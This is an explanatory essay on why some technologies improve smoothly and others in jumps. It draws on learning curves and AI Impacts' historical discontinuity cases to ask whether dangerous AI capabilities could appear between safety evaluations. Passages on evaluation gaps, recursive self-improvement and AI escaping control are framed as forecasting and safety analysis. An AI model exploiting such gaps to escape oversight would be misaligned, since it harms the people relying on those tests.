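# Why some technologies improve smoothly and others in jumps, and what this implies for dangerous AI capabilities

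## What smooth and lumpy progress mean and how a jump is measured

Technological progress is the improvement over time in what a technology can do, or the fall in what it costs. Its pattern varies widely between technologies. The price of solar panels has fallen for more than four decades at a rate regular enough to forecast. Explosives gained little power per kilogram for centuries, until the first atomic bombs increased it by a factor of thousands in 1945. Engineers and economists have long wanted to know why these patterns differ, since a forecast that suits solar panels fails badly for explosives. The question now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers and governments try to find out whether a system has a dangerous ability before anyone can misuse it.

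Progress is smooth when it comes in many small steps, so that the past trend predicts the next value well. It is lumpy when a few large steps make up much of the total improvement, often with stalls between them, when the quantity hardly improves. A jump is a single advance well above the past trend. Smooth progress can be fast, as when a quantity keeps doubling every few months.

The economist Robin Hanson uses the word "lumpy" in this debate. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, he reads the literature on innovation as showing mostly small advances, with an occasional bigger one. His judgement is about innovation as a whole, and a single technology can still behave quite differently.

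### Wright's law

The best-known pattern of smooth progress concerns cost. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that each doubling of cumulative production cut the labour-hours needed to build an aeroplane by 20%, as *Where are my damn learning curves?* recounts. Economists call this regular fall a learning curve, and its usual formula is Wright's law:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^−b

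Here a is the cost of the first unit, cumulative output is the number of units made so far, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^−b, which is a fractional drop of 1 − 2^−b, called the learning rate. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.32 as a typical value of b. That makes 2^−b about 0.8, so the 200th unit costs about 80% as much as the 100th.

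Suppose the first unit costs $100. The second costs $80, the fourth $64, the eighth about $51, and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about $11. The first 20% cut took one additional unit, and the tenth took 512. So an industry has to keep multiplying its output for its costs to keep falling at the same yearly pace.

Our World in Data's *Learning curves* puts the learning rate for solar panels at 20%, an average over many studies. It also reports that the price fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while cumulative capacity doubled almost 21 times. Those end points imply a fall of about 24% per doubling. At 20%, the 2019 price would have been about a dollar per watt. A footnote on the page arrives at 19.3%, but its calculation mistakenly uses the 31% price change per doubling as the exponent b.

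Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a microprocessor doubles about every two years, ties progress to time, whereas Wright's law ties it to output. When production grows exponentially, the two laws give the same forecasts, so it is hard to tell which one applies. Forecasters still compare them. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), for example, compares three versions of Wright's law with one of Moore's for solar costs in different countries.

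A correlation between rising output and falling prices also doesn't prove that production lowers costs, because falling prices raise demand and so raise output. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer studied the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons for reasons unrelated to price. Our World in Data reports that prices fell faster as wartime production grew, then fell more slowly again after the war. This is good evidence that producing more of something lowers its cost.

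According to Our World in Data, most technologies do not follow the law, including bicycles, fridges and coal power plants. Engineers apply it selectively when they estimate the cost of machines that nobody has yet built in quantity. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it only to parts that repetition could plausibly make cheaper, such as identical magnet modules and standardised buildings.

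### Measuring a jump in years

A learning curve describes what a trend looks like while it lasts. To size a departure from one, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts the new gain into years of progress at the old rate and subtracts the years that really passed:

jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past gain per year − years elapsed

Suppose a quantity stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. After five more years the trend would bring it to 610, but a new invention brings it to 800 instead. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the jump is 95 years of progress.

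The measure is useful because it puts ships, telegraphs and computer programs on one scale. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applies it to 38 historical trends, counting a jump of at least ten years as substantial and one of at least a hundred years as large. It also marks some jumps as "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it, which is a matter of judgement.

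The size of the jump depends on the old rate of progress as much as on the new invention. If the quantity had been rising by 40 units a year, reaching 800 would have been exactly on trend. The size also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. If an analyst treats the rise of 2 units a year as compound growth of a third of one per cent, the jump shrinks from 95 years to about 81. When progress speeds up for good, the analyst must also decide when to treat the new pace as the trend. AI Impacts generally does so at the third data point, so a lasting increase in speed is counted as a jump or two at first and as ordinary progress afterwards.

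The formula gives a jump of zero if a quantity stands still for a hundred years and then makes up all the expected progress in a day, because the quantity never gets ahead of its trend. Yet such progress is about as lumpy as progress can be, and a forecaster would have been wrong throughout the hundred years.

### Performance, pass-or-fail results and effects in the world

People who disagree about whether a technology jumped are often talking about different things. One may mean the technology's underlying performance, another a pass-or-fail result that depends on that performance, and a third the technology's effects on other people.

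Computer chess shows the difference between the first two. The Elo scale rates players by their results, and the gap between two ratings gives the share of points each player can expect to score against the other. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The public remembers 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that the climb from human beginner level to superhuman play took about 49 years.

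A steady rise in ratings can produce an abrupt change in who wins. *Horses*, a short 2025 talk by Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the gain in computer chess at 50 Elo points a year. Over ten years, that takes a program from 250 points below a human player to 250 points above, and raises its expected score against that player from 19% to 81%. Jones describes a steeper swing, with grandmasters going from winning 90% of their games to losing 90% within a decade. That would take roughly 76 Elo points a year, so the figures are best read as approximate. The answer to a yes-or-no question such as "can it beat the champion?" changes even more abruptly, in a single afternoon. Some researchers suspect that pass-or-fail scoring also helped make some language-model abilities seem to appear suddenly.

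A technology's effects can arrive suddenly even when the technology improves smoothly. Jones's main example is the horse. Engines improved by roughly 20% a decade for two centuries, but about 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Farmers cared whether a machine could replace a horse at an acceptable price, and that could change within a few years without a sudden improvement in engines. The opposite can also happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a case in which AI improves very fast inside laboratories but has no visible effect on the economy because the developers have not yet released it, so outsiders would see the jump late and all at once.

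Whether a technology appears to jump can depend on what is measured. AI Impacts lists eight possible measures of progress for a new cotton gin, a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton. They include the cotton it can clean per minute in perfect conditions, the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cotton, and the number of injuries. A new gin might clean far more cotton per minute without changing the number of injuries. Nuclear weapons arrived thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts could not establish that they were a cheaper way to blow things up. An analyst who searches through enough measures can find a jump almost anywhere, but some measures are worthless, such as AI Impacts' example of the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street.

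The way progress is measured can also change partway through a trend. The one irregularity in the chess ratings, a gain four years ahead of trend in 2008, came when the Swedish association that compiles them moved some programs to faster computers. A much stronger program topped the list at the same time, and AI Impacts concludes that both contributed. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare AI models, can mislead even when they don't change. Each covers a narrow range of difficulty, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out, so scores can rise sharply while ability grows steadily. Once most models score near the top, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer separates them, and scores level off even if ability keeps growing.

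The spacing of observations distorts the measurement of a jump as much as a poor choice of measure does. If the quantity that went from 600 to 800 in five years actually rose by 40 units every year, yearly readings would show a jump of 19 years at the first reading, perhaps a smaller one at the next, and then a new, faster trend. The jump of 95 years appears only if there are no readings between the start and end of the five years. Long gaps can also hide a jump. If the quantity rises from 600 to 700 in one year and then stalls for 49, yearly readings show a jump of 49 years, while a single reading at the end of the half-century lies exactly on the old trend of 2 units a year.

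### Features that may explain the difference

Several features of a technology might decide whether its progress runs smoothly:

- When many independent improvements add up to the total, no single one of them can move it far.
- Coupling, which is the number of other parts that must change when one part changes, makes improvements harder to find, and a bottleneck, a part that limits the whole however good the rest becomes, can hold everything up until somebody fixes it.
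- A threshold is a level at which the result changes in kind, as when a nuclear chain reaction begins to sustain itself.
- Where many people have already worked hard on the measured quantity, they have probably found most of the easy large gains.
- A small unit that factories make by the million gives engineers more chances to learn than a huge one that they build once a decade.
- A sudden concentration of money can squeeze decades of ordinary work into a few years.
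- A technology that helps its makers to improve it can speed up its own progress.

McNerney and colleagues have modeled coupling and bottlenecks mathematically, but the evidence for most of the other features comes from comparing historical cases, where several features usually occur together. The atomic bomb, for example, depended on both a threshold and an enormous wartime budget, so we can't determine from that case alone which mattered more.

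### AI models and the tests for dangerous capabilities

A general-purpose AI model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text, images or other data and can then carry out many tasks. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in that learning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, doubling roughly every five months, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a further factor of two to six each year. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused the model or it escaped control, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Harmful abilities tend to develop alongside useful ones, since a model that writes working software can also help write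 malware.

Developers and outside bodies look for dangerous abilities by running evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Testers might give the model a simulated company network to break into, or questions that a specialist in a virus laboratory would need to answer. Each evaluation tests one version of a model on one date, with the prompts and tools the testers supplied. Bengio and colleagues note that results depend heavily on those details, which makes it hard to show with confidence that a model cannot do something.

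Testers therefore rely on the trend, at least implicitly, whenever they decide how long a reassuring result remains valid. If the danger line in the earlier example is 700, a tester who reads 600 and trusts the trend expects fifty years of warning. But if the next reading is 800, the last test before the crossing gave no cause for alarm, and people must build the safeguards after the ability exists. More frequent tests would help if the quantity had climbed quickly through the values in between, but much less if it had gone from 600 to 800 in one step. In that case, only a wide safety margin would have helped.

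Experts disagree about which of these situations AI resembles. Bengio and colleagues report that specific abilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers dispute how unpredictable those abilities really are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* contrasts two views of the longer run. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects continuous and observable gains over years. In an older argument, the statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggest that AI that automates much of AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks. Developers who run a test every six months would then see several years of progress, at the old rate, between one test and the next.

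## A search for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched historical trends for sudden jumps to establish a base rate, the frequency of an event in comparable earlier cases. To estimate how suddenly AI might improve, a forecaster can start from that rate and adjust it for whatever is special about AI.

### Choosing and counting the cases

AI Impacts looked for examples of sudden jumps by asking people on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for good answers and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. It gathered about ninety suggestions, including inventions, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and whole trends, such as the height of buildings. To investigate a suggestion, the researchers needed a quantity that the invention should have improved and enough old records to show how that quantity had been changing. They dropped many suggestions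 for lack of data, and about fifty remain unexamined or unfinished.

AI Impacts ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the spans of bridges to deaths from syphilis. It counted 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them more than a century. Many of the 88 are doubtful. Figures for book production in Western Europe, for example, exist only for every fifty or hundred years, so a point can easily lie a century ahead of the best guess. Only 14 of the century-scale jumps were also robust departures from a clear earlier trend, and these came from ten events.

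Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contain at least one of those 14 jumps. That is at best an upper bound for technology in general, because people asked for examples of sudden change will mostly suggest things that changed suddenly. Other errors make the figure too low. The researchers covered only part of the history of some trends, and they required a clear earlier trend, which excludes inventions that arrived when records were poor. The price of books fell steeply after the invention of printing, but it had fallen about as steeply not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment, so AI Impacts could not call the second fall a clear break. These omissions probably affect the figure less than the decision to search for jumps.

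The 32% also refers to a trend's whole recorded history. In any one year, the chance of a clear century-scale jump was about 0.1% per trend, or roughly 1% over a decade. Such jumps still accounted for 14% of the total progress in the average trend, and 38% in the trends that had one.

### The ten clearest jumps

Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) describes the ten events one by one. Grace is among the investigation's main authors.

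| Event | Year | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
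| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
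| YBa2Cu3O7, a superconductor | 1987 | highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these jumps owe more to what a person or an army wanted than to a technical breakthrough. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a ship that size was a good idea. Its holds were never full, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, while the previous record that Grace knows of was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate and carried a small payload, but the German army wanted to frighten Parisians. Gunmakers could perhaps have built one years earlier if anyone had seen a use for it.

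The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 because aeroplanes had to pass a threshold of range before they could compete for it. Ships had held the record until then, and passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. Aeroplanes improved much more quickly after 1903, but their gains in speed did not affect the record until their range reached the 1,600 or so miles of a non-stop crossing. A modified bomber then made the trip in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. If the Wright brothers' machine of 1903 had had the range, its top speed of 30 miles an hour would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships.

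A jump in transatlantic speed was unavoidable with missiles, because nobody could have built a slow intercontinental missile first. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its engines have to give it enough speed at the start to reach the target. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, that is about 7,000 knots, whereas the Lockheed Constellation, which set a record in 1945, averaged 288. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have forecast the jump, even though it couldn't be predicted from the speeds of earlier aircraft.

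Jumps also depended on the kind of measure. AI Impacts separates features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures close to the product's purpose, such as the cotton that one worker can clean in a day. Eleven of the 16 product features had a jump of more than a century, robust or not, and none of the six measures close to a product's purpose did. Eleven trends picked at random from the 22 would include none of those six less than 1% of the time.

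That calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because some trends overlap heavily. Four of the 38 are different records for the tallest structure or building. The zero also depends on a judgement about old data. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of over a thousand years in cotton cleaned per worker, but AI Impacts suspects that its records are missing earlier machines. Even so, the pattern is plausible, because people who badly want a result work on it constantly and take small gains as they find them. By contrast, few people before 1918 had reason to care how high a shell could fly.

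Fast progress often continued for a while after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump, though Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. In one extreme example, the record height for a structure had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 to 13 metres when Egypt's Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. About a century later the record was 146.5 metres, and nobody beat it for nearly four thousand years.

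### Nuclear weapons

An explosive's relative effectiveness factor is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, from gunpowder to the best chemical explosives of the 1940s, the factor rose from around 0.5 to 2, or one doubling every 500 years. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, had a factor of about 4,500. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the earlier rate, based on these round figures. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gives about 7,000 years. Other ways of drawing the earlier trend still give more than 3,000.

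The bomb combined a new energy source with a threshold and a huge budget, but most of the jump's size came from the energy source. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, whereas fission splits the nucleus, where much stronger forces act. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, compares the energy in a kilogram of various materials: 4.6 megajoules for TNT, 142 for hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel in the comparison, and about 80 million for uranium. Even the weakest nuclear source on the list holds thousands of times as much energy as hydrogen, and the list has nothing in between, so weapon designers who moved from chemical to nuclear energy had to cross that gap.

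The threshold is the critical mass. When an atom of uranium or plutonium splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface, and the reaction dies out. Above the critical mass, each split causes more than one further split on average, and the reaction multiplies almost instantly. Grace argued that this ruled out feeble nuclear bombs, so the first one had to be powerful. A reader objected that feeble ones are possible. Impure plutonium can produce a "fizzle", and the United States later built the Davy Crockett, which had the force of only about 10 tons of TNT. But the Davy Crockett was so light that it was still hundreds of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

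The critical mass can explain only part of the jump. Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that physicists discovered fission in 1938 and the first bomb exploded less than seven years later. Even if bombs had grown stronger gradually over that period, explosives would have gained about a thousand years of progress at the old rate each year. The threshold may therefore have turned a few years of growth into a single jump, but the jump was so large because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Progress stayed fast over the next fifteen years, and by 1960 the best weapons were about 5 million times as powerful as TNT, a thousandfold gain on the first bombs.

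The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Around half of that went on enriching uranium by several methods in parallel, which cost more but saved time. The money mainly affected when the bomb arrived. If a peacetime programme had taken twenty years longer, the jump would have shrunk only from about 7,000 years to about 6,980. The physics may also have encouraged the spending, since a government that cannot buy a modest version of a weapon has more reason to pay for a large one.

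Nuclear weapons brought no clear jump in the cost of explosive energy. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that an additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, and that the first nine bombs averaged $111,000 per ton including development. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the same energy. These figures are rough because the price of a bomb comes from an anecdote and the conventional prices exclude the casing. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, adds that a nuclear raid needs one aircraft where a conventional raid of the same force needs many, so the total cost of an attack may have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive.

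Grace considers two reasons why cost might improve smoothly. The first is that if every possible project gets a little cheaper each year, somebody will start each one as soon as it is worth doing, so none will be an enormous bargain when it arrives. This does not fit the atomic bomb, because hardly any physicist thought it possible until a few years before it existed, so no government had been waiting for the price to fall. The second is that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones. This fits the bomb better and is consistent with the contrast between product features and purposes, but a few uncertain prices are not enough to confirm it.

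### A telegraph cable, a superconductor and some smooth trends

How much of an advance the 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable was depends on the length of the message. Until then, the fastest way to send a message between New York and London was by ship, which took more than a week. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, the cable lasted only six weeks and took more than 16 hours to transmit a 98-word greeting from Queen Victoria. At that rate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The jump of 2,085 years is for a 140-character message, a length AI Impacts says it chose somewhat arbitrarily.

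The jump disappears under a broader measure, in which engineers multiply the amount of information a line can carry per second by the distance it can carry it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) tracks this product from 1840 to 2015 and finds no jump of ten years. According to a 2023 note, the page contains uncorrected errors, but they probably do not affect this conclusion.

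Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Until 1986, the highest such temperature on record rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists understood the leading theory to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. A ceramic found in 1986 superconducted at around 30 kelvin, and in 1987 a related compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen did so at over 90. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* lists the second jump as equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the rate after it as 5.7 kelvin a year. By 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin.

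The faster pace did not last, at least for materials that superconduct at ordinary pressure. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, report superconductivity at 151 kelvin and ordinary pressure in a material they had first put under high pressure. A rise from 125 to 151 kelvin over 38 years is about 0.7 kelvin a year, not far from the pace before 1986. A forecaster who extended the faster trend from 1987 would have expected room-temperature superconductors well before now.

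Several famous advances did not produce a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Chess programs improved steadily. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in the 2012 ImageNet picture-labelling contest helped start the present AI boom, was only a few years ahead of trend, but that trend was based on just two years of earlier contests. An error rate also cannot fall below zero, so when errors are already falling quickly there is little room for ten years of progress at once. Particle accelerators are stronger evidence, because their records cover a long period and show no jump in particle energy on any of three measures. Penicillin did not produce a ten-year jump in the trend of American syphilis deaths, partly because an unpleasant but effective treatment already existed.

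### Wider samples and smaller steps

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been looking for jumps. He read about each one and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps, or 24% of the sample, seemed big. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. This is well below 32%, which is consistent with that figure being an upper bound.

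Sempere's sample is more representative, but he judged most of it by eye. Several of his cases, such as the first powered flight, are things nobody had been able to do before, so there was no earlier trend to exceed. In others, such as petroleum, it isn't obvious which quantity jumped. AI Impacts had already measured eight of the entries and confirmed a jump in three, so Sempere's guess of a third is reasonable, though eight cases are very few.

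Other researchers have looked for smaller steps. In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis followed 14 technologies from four markets and found that performance rose in steps, with little improvement in between. They were testing the common idea that a technology follows a single S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) revisits this finding using 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of DigiKey and Mouser, two distributors of electronic components.

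For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they found the value that only the top 1% of each year's products reached, and defined the frontier as the best such value so far. They counted an advance whenever the frontier improved by more than about 26% from one observed year to the next. In 29 hand-picked capabilities, 49 of the 63 periods of advance lasted a single year. In the 73 three-year windows that began with an advance and had complete data, the first year accounted on average for 79% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, compared with 33% under perfectly steady growth.

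The four-fifths figure is not the share of all progress in electronics that comes in sudden steps, because M'Hamdi and Jeong chose windows that start in a year with a large gain. Almost any uneven series would exceed 33% under that rule. The frontier also never falls, which turns ordinary fluctuations into steps, and a gap in the records can make several years of gains look like one year's. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge these limits and call for comparisons with models of smooth progress. Their larger set of 204 capabilities suggests that it is also hard to predict when advances will happen. Only about 11% of the yearly observations contained an advance, and a forecasting model based on the frontier's own history got worse when the researchers added twenty facts about products and manufacturers.

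Progress can come in frequent small steps with very few jumps equal to a century of progress. For example, a component's best value might double every four years, always in a single step after three years without change. By M'Hamdi and Jeong's measure, this progress is as lumpy as possible, since the first year of each window supplies the entire gain. With yearly readings, AI Impacts' formula treats each step as a jump of three years, because four years of progress arrive in one. The investigation would not have counted these steps, since its threshold was ten years. To reach that threshold, the component would have to improve almost sevenfold in a single year.

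Progress can therefore be lumpy over a few years and smooth over several decades. An electricity company planning forty years ahead can ignore such steps, but a jump of three years' progress would be enormous for a developer deciding when to retest an AI model.

### What researchers have inferred for AI

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, debated how suddenly AI might overtake people. Yudkowsky thought one project's system might go from modest to overwhelming ability in weeks or less, and he gave five reasons. One advance can lead to a cascade of others, a process can feed its output back into itself in a cycle, and a single insight can replace a long search. An AI could also improve the abilities it uses to make improvements, which he called recursion. His fifth reason was unknown unknowns. Google DeepMind later discussed these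 reasons in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

Hanson replied that minds, like economies, get most of their power from many separate pieces of knowledge, and that competitors copy or buy most improvements from one another. If so, one project would struggle to get far ahead of the rest of the world. In work from 2000, Hanson found that very long-run growth trends point to a possible explosion in growth around the middle of this century, but he expects much of the economy to share in it.

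The historical trends give Hanson some support, since 86% of the progress in AI Impacts' average trend came from outside the clear century-scale jumps. They don't really test recursion, because people did the research behind all 38. Yudkowsky has used the atomic bomb as an analogy for it. A pile of uranium stays almost inert as people add to it, then reacts violently once it passes the critical mass, and intelligence might behave in the same way once an AI is good enough to improve itself. But as Grace points out, that is a sudden change inside one pile, and the 7,000-year jump in explosives had a different cause. Chemical explosives depend on chain reactions too. The history of explosives is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could set off a chain reaction of improvements.

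In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano argued for continuity. He wrote that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to change the world noticeably. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A common objection is that humans achieved vastly more than chimpanzees with only modestly different brains. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to develop technology, so that ability could leap ahead once it became useful, whereas AI developers aim directly at useful work. His reply relies on the same distinction between purpose and other features as the comparison of historical trends, in which none of the six measures of purpose had a century-scale jump but eleven of the 16 product features did.

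Google DeepMind, which develops some of the most capable models, bases part of its safety planning on a similar expectation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that general ability will grow fairly smoothly with computation, research effort and data, but not necessarily over calendar time. If AI systems become good at AI research, the amount of research could rise sharply, and ability with it, even if each unit of effort brought only the usual gain. Yudkowsky's cycles and recursion could then have most of the effect he feared. DeepMind answers that AI would also have to do much of the safety work, so that preparation speeds up too.

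One argument for smooth progress is that thousands of researchers and billions of dollars a year go into general AI ability, and work on that scale splits into many smaller problems. If a system needs solutions to all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If one solution can replace another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and good and bad luck partly cancel out. Researchers also tend to take the easy gains first. To check this reasoning, DeepMind cites AI Impacts' investigation, as well as benchmark results in which broad averages moved more predictably than scores on single tasks.

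Small surprises are acceptable under this plan. A model should not go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably, and surprises should be rare enough for developers to deal with each one with reasonable effort. Sudden gains should also be limited to narrow skills. Serious harm usually requires a complex plan, and DeepMind expects the model's weaker skills to hinder such a plan.

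DeepMind finds threshold effects the most convincing argument against continuity. For example, some level of coherent reasoning might make many new tasks possible at once. DeepMind replies that thresholds are common in other technologies too, yet jumps are still rare. It also gives the example of language models, which benefit from being asked to reason step by step only once they are large enough. Their performance with step-by-step reasoning improves smoothly with size, and the threshold is the point where it overtakes their performance when answering directly.

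That reassurance fails when a threshold keeps a fast-improving method from being usable until long after it would otherwise have taken the lead. By the time aeroplanes had the range to cross the Atlantic, they were four times as fast as ships. Step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, could compete with direct answers from the start, so it took the lead by a small margin. At least three of AI Impacts' ten events (the aeroplane, the missile and the bomb) involved a threshold, so the base rate for technologies in general is probably too low for a technology known to have one.

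Forecasters disagree about how far to adjust the base rate for AI. Sempere started with about a 10% chance of a sudden jump over a technology's whole lifetime and raised it to about 30% for AI, though he said he had no principled method for doing so. One reason to go lower is that the feared jump would have to come at a particular point, around human-level ability. Another is that decades of work have already used up many of the easy gains. Some critics would rather study the physics or the engineering directly. A forecaster would have learned more about nuclear weapons from the measured masses of uranium and its fission products than from any trend in explosives. But even experts can miss such clues. Ernest Rutherford, a Nobel laureate, dismissed power from nuclear reactions as "moonshine" days before the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

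Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. For a quantity that doubles every 500 years, as the power of explosives once did, a gain of 1.4% puts it ten years ahead. For one that doubles every year, a ten-year jump takes a roughly thousandfold gain. Training compute grows so fast that an AI model could use five times as much as the trend predicted and still be only one year ahead. AI Impacts' method would not record that as a jump, but the model's new abilities might well surprise its developer.

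DeepMind's argument is about general ability, which developers work hard to improve. Skill at breaking into computer networks, or at explaining how to grow a virus, may be largely a by-product of that work. In AI Impacts' terms, such a skill would then be closer to a product feature than to a product's purpose, and most of the large jumps occurred in product features. DeepMind's point about weaker skills limits this worry only for harms that require many abilities at once. If an attacker lacks only one skill, a sudden gain in an AI's ability to provide it could be enough.

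## Solar panels and nuclear reactors

Solar panels and nuclear reactors both produce electricity, and their buyers care most about cost. Panels have been getting cheaper for fifty years, while reactors in most countries have not. AI Impacts' distinction between purposes and product features cannot explain this difference, because cost is close to the purpose of both technologies. Much of the difference seems to come from how the parts of each design depend on one another and how often people get to build each one again.

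### Fifty years of cheaper solar panels

A solar module is a finished panel of connected silicon cells behind glass. According to the ITRPV (2026), a yearly roadmap that manufacturers and research institutes compile, the average module cost $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025. Between 1976 and 2025 the price fell by about 26% for each doubling of cumulative shipments, which had reached 3,178 gigawatts.

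That average combines periods with different learning rates. TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025* gives the rate for 2006 to 2025 alone as 40.8%. Prices have also departed from the curve for years at a time. Solar companies used to rely on silicon wafers that chipmakers had rejected, and when they outgrew that supply, the price of purified silicon surged between 2005 and 2008. More recently, the industry has built too many factories. By the end of 2025 it could make about 1,460 gigawatts of modules a year, but it shipped only 706 that year. Some of the recent fall in price may therefore reflect thin profits rather than cheaper production.

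Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, avoid this problem by estimating what panels cost to make. Their estimates, in 2015 dollars, are $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012. They add up the cost of silicon, other materials such as glass and silver paste, and inputs that cost less per panel in a bigger factory, such as labour and machinery. They then divide by the panel's power output, which depends on its efficiency (the share of sunlight it turns into electricity), and allow for the panels the factory scraps.

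Dividing the credit between these changes is awkward because their effects multiply. If a manufacturer halves the silicon in a panel and also doubles its efficiency, the cost of silicon per watt falls by three-quarters. Counted alone, each change would have cut it by half, and the two halves add up to more than the actual saving. Kavlak and colleagues solve this by working with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

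contribution of a change = typical cost × ln(new factor ÷ old factor)

The typical cost lies between the cost at the start of the period and the cost at the end. In the example, each change multiplies the cost by one half, so each gets half the credit. The real figures came out like this:

| Change | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the fall, 2001–2012 | Share of the fall, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
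| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Thinner wafers and less wasted silicon | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer scrapped panels | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

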